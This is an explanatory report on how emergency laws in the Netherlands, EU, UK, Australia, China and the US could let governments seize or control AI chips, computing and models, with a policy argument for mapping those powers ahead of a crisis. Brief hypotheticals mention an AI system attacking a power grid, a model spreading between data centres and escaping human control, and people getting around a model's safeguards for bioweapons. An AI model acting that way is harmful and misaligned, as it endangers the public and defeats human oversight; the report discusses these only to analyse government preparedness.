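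The order gave the minister a fairly narrow veto. The minister didn't take any shares, run the factories or tell Nexperia whom to supply. News reports of a Dutch "takeover" often combined the order with a separate court case. On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, found "well founded reasons to doubt" how Nexperia was being run. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and soon afterwards put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

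China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October, before the Dutch government had announced the order, by barring Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips. About 70% of Nexperia's output passed through China, so carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda cut production in North America and stopped a plant in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop some production. In late October, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters worsened the shortage by halting wafer shipments to its Dongguan plant in a dispute with the managers there.

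Exports began to recover in November, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met and China started granting exemptions. On 19 November, 50 days after invoking the Act, Karremans suspended his order. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called China's steps to restore chip supplies "a show of goodwill". The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech didn't regain control of the company.

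A Dutch minister used a law meant to keep essential goods available to intervene in the chipmaker Nexperia, but within weeks customers could not get its chips. The Dutch government could control decisions at the company's headquarters in Nijmegen but not its plant in Dongguan, China. A government that took charge of an AI chip designer would have the same problem if the designer relied on factories in Taiwan.

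The Act also fits AI chips, which are plainly goods, much better than computing time, which is a service. An order like the one issued to Nexperia could have stopped a cloud company from moving 20,000 chips out of the country, but it wouldn't have let the Dutch army use them.

### The European Union's rules for shortages

The Netherlands acted under its own law, although the EU already had one for chip shortages. The *Chips Act* (2023) lets EU governments activate a "crisis stage" only if serious disruptions are causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for making them, and those shortages are keeping critical sectors from getting or repairing essential products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the activation, and the national governments decide by qualified majority in the Council. The crisis stage can last up to 12 months, and the governments can extend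 it.

During a crisis stage, the Commission can issue priority-rated orders under article 26. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and it can use these orders only as a last resort. The chipmaker must put the order ahead of its other contracts, at a fair and reasonable price, and isn't liable if this causes it to breach those contracts. If it can't fill the order, or if doing so would cause particular hardship, it can ask the Commission to review the decision.

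This resembles the DPA, but the EU power covers far fewer companies. It applies mainly to chip factories that have sought a special status under the Act, which brings faster permits, and to companies that accepted the duty in return for public money. A company that sought neither the status nor the money usually can't receive an order. The duty is therefore closer to a subsidy condition than to the DPA's power over any firm the president finds capable of the work.

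For a company, the penalties are much heavier than the DPA's $10,000 fine. The Commission can charge up to 1.5% of a firm's average daily turnover for each working day that it disobeys. A chipmaker with annual sales of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so it could owe €150,000 for each working day, or about €3 million a month.

The Chips Act also covers conflicts with other countries' emergency laws. A European chipmaker that receives a priority order from a foreign government must tell the Commission. If the foreign order threatens Europe's critical sectors, the Commission can issue its own order in response. A company with factories on both sides of the Atlantic could then have two orders for the same production line, each with a legal claim to priority.

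The Act affects AI through its powers over chips. Its list of critical sectors includes digital infrastructure, so the Commission could in principle have chips sent to a data centre ahead of a games company. But European factories make few of the most advanced AI chips. Article 26 also covers only making and supplying chips, not renting out computers that already contain them, so it wouldn't give any government access to the 20,000 chips in the cloud company's racks.

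The EU didn't activate the crisis stage during the Nexperia shortage. It is unclear whether doing so would have helped much, because the EU could not have used Article 26 to make the Dongguan plant ship chips.

A second law, the European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), deals with crises that disrupt trade inside the EU and has applied since May 2026. EUR-Lex's summary, *EU internal market emergency measures*, lists keeping critical goods and services available among the Act's aims. The Council can declare an emergency for up to six months at a time, and the Commission can then ask companies for information or send them priority-rated requests. A company may decline a priority-rated request, for example because it prefers to serve its existing customers, but if it accepts, it must put the request ahead of other work. The Act excludes semiconductors, so it would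 be more useful for things like a data centre's cooling equipment.

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2023 Chips Act, partly to fix the EU's "insufficient crisis-preparedness capabilities". *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) mentions "the data centres powering the artificial intelligence (AI) revolution" in the opening lines of its explanatory memorandum, which gives the reasons for the proposal but doesn't create any powers. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes the proposal's crisis tools as monitoring, information requests, priority-rated orders and joint procurement, all of which the 2023 Act already has in some form. The same package includes a Cloud and AI Development Act, so computing may get a law of its own. The 2023 Act remains in force until the EU's legislators adopt the new chips law.

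### The United Kingdom: broad powers for 30 days

The UK's main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make regulations containing almost any provision they think appropriate for dealing with an emergency. They can use these regulations to requisition or destroy property, or to forbid travel or specified activities. The Act doesn't mention chips, computing or AI, but its powers are broad enough to cover them.

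The Act's trigger is much stricter than the DPA's. It requires an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The Act lists what counts as damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to energy, communications, transport or health services. Ministers could almost certainly use the Act if an AI system were attacking the electricity grid, but they couldn't use it in peacetime just because the army wanted more computing power.

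Ministers must also be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing laws would be too slow or not effective enough. They must say so in the regulations and describe the emergency there. The King formally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

Regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as possible, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Priority orders in the United States don't face a comparable vote. Courts can also strike the regulations down for breaching human rights law, which they can't do to an Act of Parliament.

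If the threat was serious enough, ministers could requisition the 20,000 chips. They would need at least two sets of regulations to keep the chips for 60 days, and Parliament would vote on each. The Act allows requisition "with or without compensation", so the cloud company might not get the $86.4 million that an American company would earn from a priority order at its normal price. The company could still argue that taking its property without compensation violated its rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

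British governments have been reluctant to use these powers. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, ministers asked Parliament for a new law instead. They might do the same in an AI emergency if they had a few days, but they might not have that long if a model were spreading between data centres.

Some MPs want a more specific power. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers". These would cover the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems used in them, "in the event of an AI security or operational emergency", according to the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment* from ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as a system that poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential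 services or national security.

The government introduced the bill in November 2025. It would treat certain data centres as essential services and give their operators security and reporting duties, as Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains. As introduced, it covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if a company ran the centre only for its own use. A cluster of 20,000 modern AI chips can draw nearly 30 megawatts, including cooling, so an AI developer running one in its own data centre would still be covered.

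Sobel's choice between closing a data centre and closing an AI system matters because a large data centre may also hold hospital records and payment systems, and shutting it down could cause another emergency. Stopping only the dangerous model would do less damage, but officials would have to know which machines it was using.

By the summer of 2026 the bill had reached the House of Lords, where peers were preparing to debate the changes listed in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, which suggests they didn't think they already had a suitable power. Restricting access would keep people from using a model, but unlike a shutdown, it might allow the developer to go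 on training it.

### Australia: stepping into a data centre

Australia comes closest to naming computing in an emergency law that is already in force. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which the Australian Government (2026) republished with its latest changes in June, includes a category called "critical data storage or processing asset". The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber laws, reproduces a definition of the underlying service that covers storing and processing people's data, and training a model is data processing in the ordinary sense.

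But a data centre falls into the category only if it mainly serves government bodies, or holds or processes important data for another critical business, such as a bank or a power company. A data centre that only trains models for a private developer probably falls outside. The home affairs minister could still bring it in by privately declaring it critical, if its loss would endanger the economy, defence or national security and publicity would add to the risk.

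Once a data centre is covered, the government has two main powers over it. The first, in section 32 (also in the Cyber Policy Portal), lets the minister order an operator to do or refrain from doing something if there is a risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security", even without an attack or an emergency. The minister must first have tried to negotiate in good faith, have an adverse assessment of the company from the security service, and conclude that no other regulatory system would deal with the risk. The Pentagon didn't have to meet any similar requirements before threatening Anthropic with the DPA.

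The second power, in Part 3A, is for serious incidents. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Responding to Serious Cyber Security Incidents* (2022) describes its three tools, which get stronger at each step:

- an information direction, which makes the company explain what is happening
- an action direction, which makes it do something about the incident
- an intervention request, which asks a government agency to act on the company's systems directly

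The agency is the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence service. It can enter the premises, install programs on the company's computers and disconnect machines from the network. The DPA does not let American officials do that.

Suppose criminals steal an AI model, run it on rented chips in a Sydney data centre that also serves a bank, and use it to attack the power grid. The government could first order the operator to hand over its logs, and then order it to cut off the machines. The second order requires the minister to conclude that the operator is unwilling or unable to respond properly itself. If an order wouldn't work, perhaps because the operator had lost control of its systems, the Signals Directorate could cut off the machines.

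That last step also needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. Each authorization lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another. The government must report on the incident to a parliamentary intelligence committee afterwards.

Review by the courts is weaker. Lander & Rogers note that a company can't challenge a Part 3A decision under the statute Australians normally use to contest government decisions. It can still go to the High Court, because the constitution guarantees that court's power to review what ministers do, but that route is slower and has narrower grounds. The constitution also requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, but a company whose servers the government disconnected for two weeks would struggle to show that they had been acquired.

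In 2024, Parliament extended the Act to more of the systems in which companies store important data and let officials manage the consequences of an incident as well as the incident itself (Australian Government, 2024). Ministers could now direct a cloud company to take over a hospital's systems after a flood destroyed the hospital's own servers. Part 3A still requires an incident, so ministers could not use it to get 20,000 chips for a new military project.

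### China: mobilising the whole economy

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on 1 October. It gives the government broader power than any discussed so far, but the government can use most of its powers of compulsion only after a formal decision to mobilize. On paper, that is a stricter condition than Title I of the DPA sets.

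The official text of China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), allows mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to mobilize all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can use the law's measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time.

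The revision of China's National Defense Mobilization Law adds the phrase "development interests". According to a commentary by the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), the phrase covers China's overseas interests, economic growth and technology supply chains. On that reading, a foreign ban on selling AI chips to China could be a reason to mobilize.

Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* quotes the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which expects the phrase "direct threat" to let Beijing use the law without a war. The conclusion is right, but that phrase applies only to the law's shortened mobilization procedure. Ordinary mobilization requires only a threat, and the law's article on it doesn't mention war.

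Chinese companies also have duties before any mobilization. They must answer government surveys of what they could contribute. Companies assigned military research, production or repair work must build specialist teams, hold regular drills, and stock the necessary equipment, technology, data and software.

The surveys may matter more than they seem to, because they could help officials organize civilian firms quickly in a war. Domino Theory cites an estimate by researchers in Beijing that China's drone industry, which has about 70% of the world's production capacity, could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs. A Chinese defence think tank blamed the shortfall on the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms at short notice. To pool AI chips from dozens of cloud companies, officials would need to know in advance where the chips were, what they could do and how they were connected.

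After mobilization, article 49 requires anyone who supplies energy, equipment, materials, technology, data or software for military production to give that work priority. An American priority rating passes down a supply chain in a similar way, but article 49 expressly includes data and software. The state compensates the companies doing the military work for their direct economic losses.

### How far the Chinese law reaches AI

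The articles on organization, planning, supplies and production in China's revised National Defence Mobilization Law don't mention AI or computing power. Article 8 directs the state to develop mobilization forces in "emerging fields", and article 7 sets up a system for collecting and using data. *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026) interviewed Xu Kui of the National Defence University, who counted AI among the emerging fields, along with the oceans, space, cyberspace and biology. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law said that mobilization now extended to scheduling computing power. These are scholars' interpretations and not part of the statute, but the army's newspaper published them within a month of the law taking effect.

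Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) wrongly states that article 8 brings AI "explicitly" into the law. Datenna sells research on Chinese firms' military links, so it benefits when customers worry about those links.

Samantha Hoffman, who studies Chinese mobilization, makes a more careful case in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, arguing from the April draft that a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 exists in a legal system "that treats it as a mobilizable asset". She also thinks companies must treat readiness for military use as a permanent condition. The final text supports her first point, since a model is software and its maker supplies technology. Her second point holds most clearly for companies already assigned a military task. Other developers have a vague general duty to prepare "according to law" and a specific duty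 to answer surveys.

A government's most direct way to get computing power under this law is to requisition it. Under the April draft, reproduced in NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), the armed forces say what they need, and a local government takes it from the owner and issues a receipt. The government can take facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, but only after mobilization and only if reserves can't meet the need in time. Afterwards it must return the property in working order and pay fair compensation for damage and direct losses.

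Under those rules, officials could take the 20,000 chips for 60 days, or for as long as the threat lasted, because the law sets no fixed time limit. Compensation would probably exclude much of the profit the owner could have made by renting the chips to someone else.

Unlike the draft, the final law includes expropriation in the chapter on civilian property. 愛傳媒 explains that requisition is temporary, while expropriation transfers ownership to the state. Yang Tai-yuan, who runs a security firm in Taiwan, called the new law "a blank check" and told Radio Taiwan International that foreign companies operating in China could also lose property under it.

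Foreign developers keep few of their best models or chips in China, so they have less to lose there than foreign manufacturers do. Some Chinese developers rent chips in other countries, and a local government in China can't requisition a data centre in, say, Malaysia. It could order the developer to use its rented hours for military work, but the data centre's owner could then close the account.

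The draft would also let officials require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "national defence service" after mobilization, with exemptions for groups such as carers and pregnant women. The age limits wouldn't apply to people with special technical skills. Unlike American officials using the DPA, the Chinese government could therefore try to make a developer's researchers stay.

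It also listed telecommunications and cybersecurity companies among those that must provide such service, and Datenna reports that article 60 of the final law does too. China licenses data centres as a type of telecommunications business, so many cloud companies would probably count as telecommunications companies.

A company that objected would have little chance of stopping an order. Under the draft, officials could fine a company that missed a deadline and force it to comply. If mobilization disrupted the courts, the draft would pause lawsuits and claims for state compensation. Officials who took property without giving a receipt, or who failed to return it, would face discipline. According to Datenna, the final law also requires special measures to meet a test of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness". Chinese courts aren't independent of the Communist Party, so enforcing that test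 would mostly be up to the officials' superiors.

### The laws side by side

The table compares the main power in each place. The Dutch column describes the Nexperia order, and the Australian one describes Part 3A.

| | Netherlands | EU Chips Act | United Kingdom | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of losing goods in an emergency | Chip shortage that harms critical sectors | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Serious incident at critical infrastructure | Threat to the state or its development interests |
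| Who decides | One minister | The Council, then the Commission | Ministers, usually through the King | Home affairs minister | Standing Committee, or cabinet and military if urgent |
| Main finding | Company decisions endanger supply | Order is necessary and a last resort | Urgent need that existing law can't meet | Company is unwilling or unable to respond | A threat exists |
| Time limit | One year | 12 months, extendable | 30 days, renewable | 20 days, renewable | Until the threat ends |
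| Review | Dutch courts | EU courts | Parliament and courts | Parliamentary committee, limited court review | Mostly internal |
| Compensation | General law on disproportionate losses | Fair price for the order | Optional under the Act | Just terms if property is acquired | Direct losses |
| What it names | Goods | Chips | Neither chips nor computing | Data storage and processing | Data and software |

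None of these laws mentions AI in its main powers. The EU's law mentions chips, Australia's mentions data processing, and China's mentions data and software, to which Chinese scholars add AI and computing power in their commentary. Only the British shutdown amendment would create a power specifically over AI systems, and it would let ministers switch them off but not use them. The laws that mention part of the AI supply chain aren't necessarily the most powerful. The EU can give orders to only a few chipmakers, while the British Act, which doesn't mention any part of the supply chain, could apply to almost all of it for a month.

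Elsewhere, a government would have to interpret an older law broadly. The Dutch government would have to treat computing time as a good, and Australia's would have to identify an incident before it could redirect a data centre. Almost any government would have to do the same to force a developer to retrain its model. The Chinese draft comes closest to allowing this, because it allows requisitioned property to be modified to meet military requirements. But it defines that property as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, so officials would have to argue that a model is one of these.

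## The case for debating and mapping the powers in advance

In most of these countries, officials who wanted to control AI in a crisis would have to work out during it how an old law applied. Baker argued in 2021 that the United States should do this work beforehand. He thought the DPA's allocation power might be better kept for a war, or for a rival country's AI breakthrough that gave it a decisive security advantage. Until then, he wrote, debate would be most useful for shaping expectations about these powers and finding the gaps in them.

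His argument rests on four premises:

1. An AI emergency in which the government reaches for these powers is plausible.
2. The law is unclear on points that would matter in such an emergency.
3. Finding this out during the emergency would cost time and encourage overreach.
4. Open debate beforehand would settle expectations and expose gaps.

Someone could accept the first three and still reject his conclusion, if debating the law doesn't make it any clearer.

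### Whether an AI emergency is plausible

Baker imagined a Chinese version of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Washington would want to mobilize companies and universities immediately, and he thought that would be a bad time to start litigating whether it had the legal authority to do so.

A sceptic might reply that governments can usually get what they need from AI companies without emergency powers, and there is now some good evidence for this. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate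 threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

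Nothing made public suggests that the government used an emergency power or needed one. But both companies cooperated, and there was time to fix the problem. If a developer had refused to help, or if criminals had already been using the weaknesses, officials might have needed to compel someone.

| What the government might need | Closest existing power | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Details from a developer that won't share them | DPA subpoena | The power may expire on 11 December |
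| New security hardware for power companies ahead of other buyers | DPA priority orders | A private company needs permission to place one |
| Rival developers comparing what they have found | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | It also expires on 11 December |
| A developer keeping its method secret | None that clearly applies | The First Amendment |

The 2015 act in the third row protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap law that extended the DPA, gave both acts the same new expiry date. Congress could therefore let the main legal protection for this kind of voluntary sharing lapse six days after the companies' announcement.

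The biggest gap is in the last row. The government's classification rules cover only information that it owns, produces or controls, so they wouldn't normally apply to a company's own discovery. Courts would strongly presume that an order against publishing was unconstitutional. In 1979 the government got a temporary order against a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government relied on a law specific to nuclear secrets and dropped the case after others published similar information. Two companies found these cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a third could probably find them too.

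The cryptography case therefore shows that a private company can suddenly discover something that affects the security of whole countries, but not that AI emergencies require emergency powers. And the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February 2026 over a contract dispute, when there was no AI emergency. Baker's argument needs only a slightly different first premise, that officials will turn to these powers whether or not there is an emergency.

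### How unclear the law is

Much of the DPA is clear enough. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year, and hardly any end up in court. The law is less certain when officials use it in unusual ways, as they probably would in an AI emergency.

Baker lists twelve unsettled issues, including whether a company must accept an order for a product it doesn't sell. That became the central question when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Three of the other issues could matter just as much for AI.

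The first concerns universities. The Act applies to any "person", which includes organizations. But the Commerce Department's rules for industry surveys and for priority orders define the term differently, and only one of those definitions mentions academic institutions. Baker thinks the statute's broad definition would prevail, but he can imagine a lawsuit over academic freedom if the government claimed priority over a university's services.

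Liability for injuries is also unsettled. Section 707 protects companies that comply with an order. Baker reads it as covering broken contracts but not torts, such as harm to a bystander, because it doesn't mention torts. But its wording, "any act or failure to act", could just as easily include them. A developer ordered to supply a model for choosing military targets would want to know which reading is right.

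Baker also asked whether an order under the DPA can override health and safety laws. The question came up in April 2020, when President Trump used the DPA to press meatpacking plants to stay open during the pandemic. Baker noted that when Congress wants one law to override others, it usually says so expressly, and the DPA has no general clause that does this. He wanted officials and Congress to settle the question in advance.

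The Justice Department gave its opinion on overriding state law only days before the Sable pipeline order, which depended on that opinion. Lawyers are less likely to tell a president no when the order is ready to sign.

Government lawyers are good at answering questions quickly when they have to, and this is the best objection to the second premise. But even Baker, a former chief judge writing without a deadline, missed things. The Maritime Administration has used section 708's voluntary agreements for decades to arrange for commercial ships and tankers to carry military cargo, yet Baker found no apparent record of anyone using them between 1950 and the pandemic. He also overlooked the 2020 allocation of masks. An official reading the Act for the first time during a crisis would probably miss more.

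Some executive branch officials may prefer to keep the law vague because that makes it a better threat, which is a good reason for Congress to clarify it.

### What the pandemic showed

Baker's main evidence for the third premise comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, as patients overwhelmed New York's hospitals, national security specialists urged the government to make full use of the DPA. In July, CNN reported that the Trump administration had made "only sparing use" of its powers while health workers were still short of masks, gowns and gloves. The administration did more in the second half of the year, but Baker concluded that it never used the Act "to full effect, nor in a strategic and transparent manner".

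The most famous order of that period did not settle whether the Act could force a company to make an unfamiliar product, because the company was already willing. On 27 March Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to get ventilators from General Motors. GM had never made one, but it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a company that had. On 8 April the government signed a contract for 30,000. Ford was also willing and had a similar partnership.

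President Biden used the same law much more readily in 2021. He had promised during his campaign to use it fully, so companies knew what to expect, and his officials worked out with them what was needed. His administration issued priority orders for vaccines and also put Title III money into producing tests and rubber gloves. Baker called this "friendly" use of the Act.

But if the same law worked badly in 2020 and well in 2021, the law can't have been the main problem. This is a serious objection to Baker's use of the pandemic as evidence, though the comparison between the two years isn't entirely fair. By 2021 officials knew which products they needed and could build on the previous year's contracts. They also had more money. Congress gave DPA activities $1 billion in the CARES Act of March 2020 and $10 billion in the American Rescue Plan a year later, according to the Congressional Research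 Service.

Some of the problems in 2020 were legal and some weren't:

| What went wrong | Law or leadership | Could advance work have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials could place priority orders for medical supplies but rarely did | Leadership | Probably not |
| Some companies reportedly put off making respirators until Congress confirmed their protection from lawsuits | Law | Yes |
| The voluntary agreement on medical supplies took almost five months | Mostly law | Yes, with a draft ready |
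| It was unclear whether keeping meat plants open overrode safety rules | Law | Yes |

The first problem was the most damaging, and a better understanding of the law wouldn't have solved it, because a good guide to the Act won't persuade a president who doesn't want to use it. The legal problems caused shorter delays, but they would have been easy to prevent. A short delay could matter more with AI, because someone can copy a stolen model in hours.

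The pandemic is also mainly evidence of hesitation, but if the third premise is right, there will be overreach as well. As an example of overreach, Baker cites the surveillance laws Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. He thinks the country took almost two decades to find a reasonable balance between security and privacy. A more recent example is Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which went further than any statute allowed.

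Baker's third premise holds, but the pandemic supports a weaker version of it than he suggests. Unclear law slowed the government down in 2020, but it was not the main reason health workers ran out of masks.

### Whether debate would settle anything

Baker's fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Since February 2026, lawyers, senators, judges and companies have argued at length about what the government can do to an AI developer. They still disagree about whether the DPA covers a retrained model, and two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about excluding Anthropic. More debate might give each side better arguments without bringing them closer to agreement.

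But that argument took place during a dispute, when everyone already knew which answer would help them. It also couldn't change the statute, whereas Baker wanted the debate to end with Congress amending the law, perhaps when it next renewed the DPA.

Anthropic would have been better off if Congress had taken his advice in 2021 and decided whether companies must accept orders for products they don't sell. If Congress had said no, the Pentagon's threat to the company would have been much weaker. Even if it had said yes, Anthropic would have known the risk before it signed a contract with the military, and could have negotiated with that in mind.

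Baker called litigation "a poor substitute for purposeful policymaking", but he also thought it would be better to test the law's reach now than in a crisis. These views are consistent if lawsuits are a second choice. A company and the government could litigate a small order in a quiet year, when neither has much to lose, and the ruling would be available in a later crisis. Such a case would be hard to arrange, because courts normally won't decide a dispute until someone has suffered or is about to suffer real harm.

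Critics also worry that preparing would signal an intention to act or make the powers easier to use. Whether debate can settle the law is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that it can do so only if Congress or an agency writes down the result.

### Ackerman's case for writing the rules first

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman made a more general case in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism. He feared that each attack would lead a frightened legislature to pass a harsher law, and that these laws would stay in force after the fear had faded. He proposed using a calm period to write a framework that would give the government strong powers quickly but make them hard to keep.

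Under his proposal, the president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of the legislature voted to continue it for two or three months. Each further extension would last two months and need a larger majority: 60% the first time, then 70%, then 80%. Once the 80% rule applied, 88 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives could end an emergency by voting against an extension. Today, ending one can take two-thirds of both chambers.

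In the earlier example of a 120-day set-aside of AI chips, if the president ordered it alone and the first approval lasted two months, Congress would have to vote by day 14 and again by about day 74. The second vote would need 60%. The government could still get the chips immediately, but it would have to persuade more people the longer it kept them.

Ackerman's plan would make sense for a market-wide allocation or an order to shut down data centres. It would be unworkable for ordinary priority orders, because Congress can't vote on hundreds of thousands of them. It also depends on emergencies being fairly short. A shortage of memory chips could last for years, and a government facing one needs a permanent policy.

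He also wanted the government to compensate innocent people it detained. The same reasoning applies to companies. If the government plans to act quickly on limited information, it should decide in advance how to compensate the companies it wrongs.

### What a map of the powers would contain

Work on AI emergencies has tended to treat the practical and legal questions separately. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three threats: a model escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and people getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The same year, Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI catalogued existing federal powers over advanced models. A legal map would combine the two by listing, for each scenario, which official could do what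 and under which law.

Mapping the powers would start with an inventory. Someone would have to keep it current, because expiry dates change and courts issue new rulings. The inventory should also record gaps, such as the lack of any clear power to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous discovery. Congress can then decide whether to fill each gap, though leaving it open may be the right choice.

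Triggers and findings can also be drafted in advance. Officials can currently make a finding that gives the public almost no information. In June 2026, the president found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", as Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported. That is nearly word for word what section 708 requires. A draft finding for AI chips could have blanks for how many chips defense programs need, how many are on sale, how long buyers are waiting, and what would happen to hospitals and other customers. An official who couldn't fill in the blanks would have a good reason to reconsider.

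The map should also name the offices that make decisions, and their deputies. An emergency at a data centre could involve the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Companies need a list too, because some emergency priority orders give them only six hours to respond. A cloud provider should know in advance which of its lawyers and engineers to call.

Exercises would show whether any of this works, but they are useful only if someone acts on the results. In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic beginning in China. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that during the exercise, federal agencies had argued over who was in charge and states had struggled to find out what equipment was available. Both problems recurred within months in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each exercise should therefore end with a list of fixes, an official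 responsible for each, and a date for checking them.

Payment is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit. Baker says it isn't clear how to set a fair market value during an emergency, and he worries that the government might pay too little or companies might charge too much. One solution would be to use the average price over the previous 90 days. If a shortage had pushed the rent for an AI chip steadily from $3 to $5 an hour during that time, the average would be $4. The government would then pay $115.2 million for 20,000 chips for 60 days, compared with $86.4 million at $3 and $144 million at $5.

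Finally, every order should have an end date, which the Sable pipeline order lacks, and officials should have to give fresh reasons to extend it.

The government could publish the legal triggers, findings, payment rules and time limits while keeping the names of particular sites secret. An enemy could use a list of the data centres officials planned to protect first.

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

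The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would require some of this work and extend most of the Defense Production Act until 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and two Democrats on 25 February, coincidentally the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved an amended version 41–0 on 15 April.

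The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as allowing the president to use Title I only during a national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill's text applies those conditions only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. It limits such control to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that the extension is essential. The Pentagon could still send a cloud company a priority order when there is no such emergency.

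The new trigger is also fairly weak. The president decides whether to declare a national emergency, and dozens of old emergencies are still in force. The bill doesn't expressly require him to declare a new one for each shortage. Because the limits still refer only to a "material", Commerce could argue that they don't apply to rented computing time.

One change, which covers all of Title I, would require the president to consider an order "necessary" for national defense, whereas current law also accepts "appropriate". Courts might not enforce the difference very strictly, but an agency would find it harder to justify an order that was merely convenient.

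The bill follows Baker's advice more closely on planning. Each agency with powers under the Act would have to submit a yearly strategy setting out what it needs from industry, how it plans to use the powers and what it expects to spend. It would also have to list every action it had taken, including priority ratings and allocations. The committee of agencies that oversees the Act would test those strategies at least once every five years in a table-top exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. The bill would also revive the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of outside experts who train in advance and join the government temporarily in an emergency. Baker says the reserve fell into disuse after the 1950s. The reserve could be useful for AI because the government can't use Title I to make a developer's engineers work for it.

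A new subcommittee on emerging technology would have to consider covering AI, semiconductors and cryptography. But its main job would be to study how such technologies affect national defense and how agencies and industry could use them to become more efficient. The bill doesn't require it to work out how the Act's powers apply to AI. The agencies' first strategies must include detailed supply plans for medicines, critical minerals and shipbuilding, but need not include them for chips or computing power. An agency could comply with these requirements without considering whether it can take over part of a data centre.

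The bill would give the government some new advantages as well:

- Agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases of "critical technologies", a term that probably includes advanced AI chips. They might use this to remove some of a company's grounds for refusing an order.
- The maximum fine for disobeying a priority order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- Officials could start talks on a voluntary agreement without the current ten-day consultation period.
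- Anyone suing over an action under the Act would have to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

The last change would at least prevent contradictory rulings from different courts. It would also stop a company from going first to a local federal judge, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. Critics such as Grabow would also object that the bill would let the DPA's fund carry $2 billion over from one year to the next, up from $750 million, and would no longer require Congress to approve large purchases and subsidies.

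The bill makes real progress on the transparency, expertise and exercises in Baker's list. It doesn't say whether a company must accept an order for a product it doesn't sell, whether section 707 covers injuries, or whether the Act overrides state law. Those questions are the most likely to delay an emergency order, and they are also the hardest to get a 41–0 vote on.

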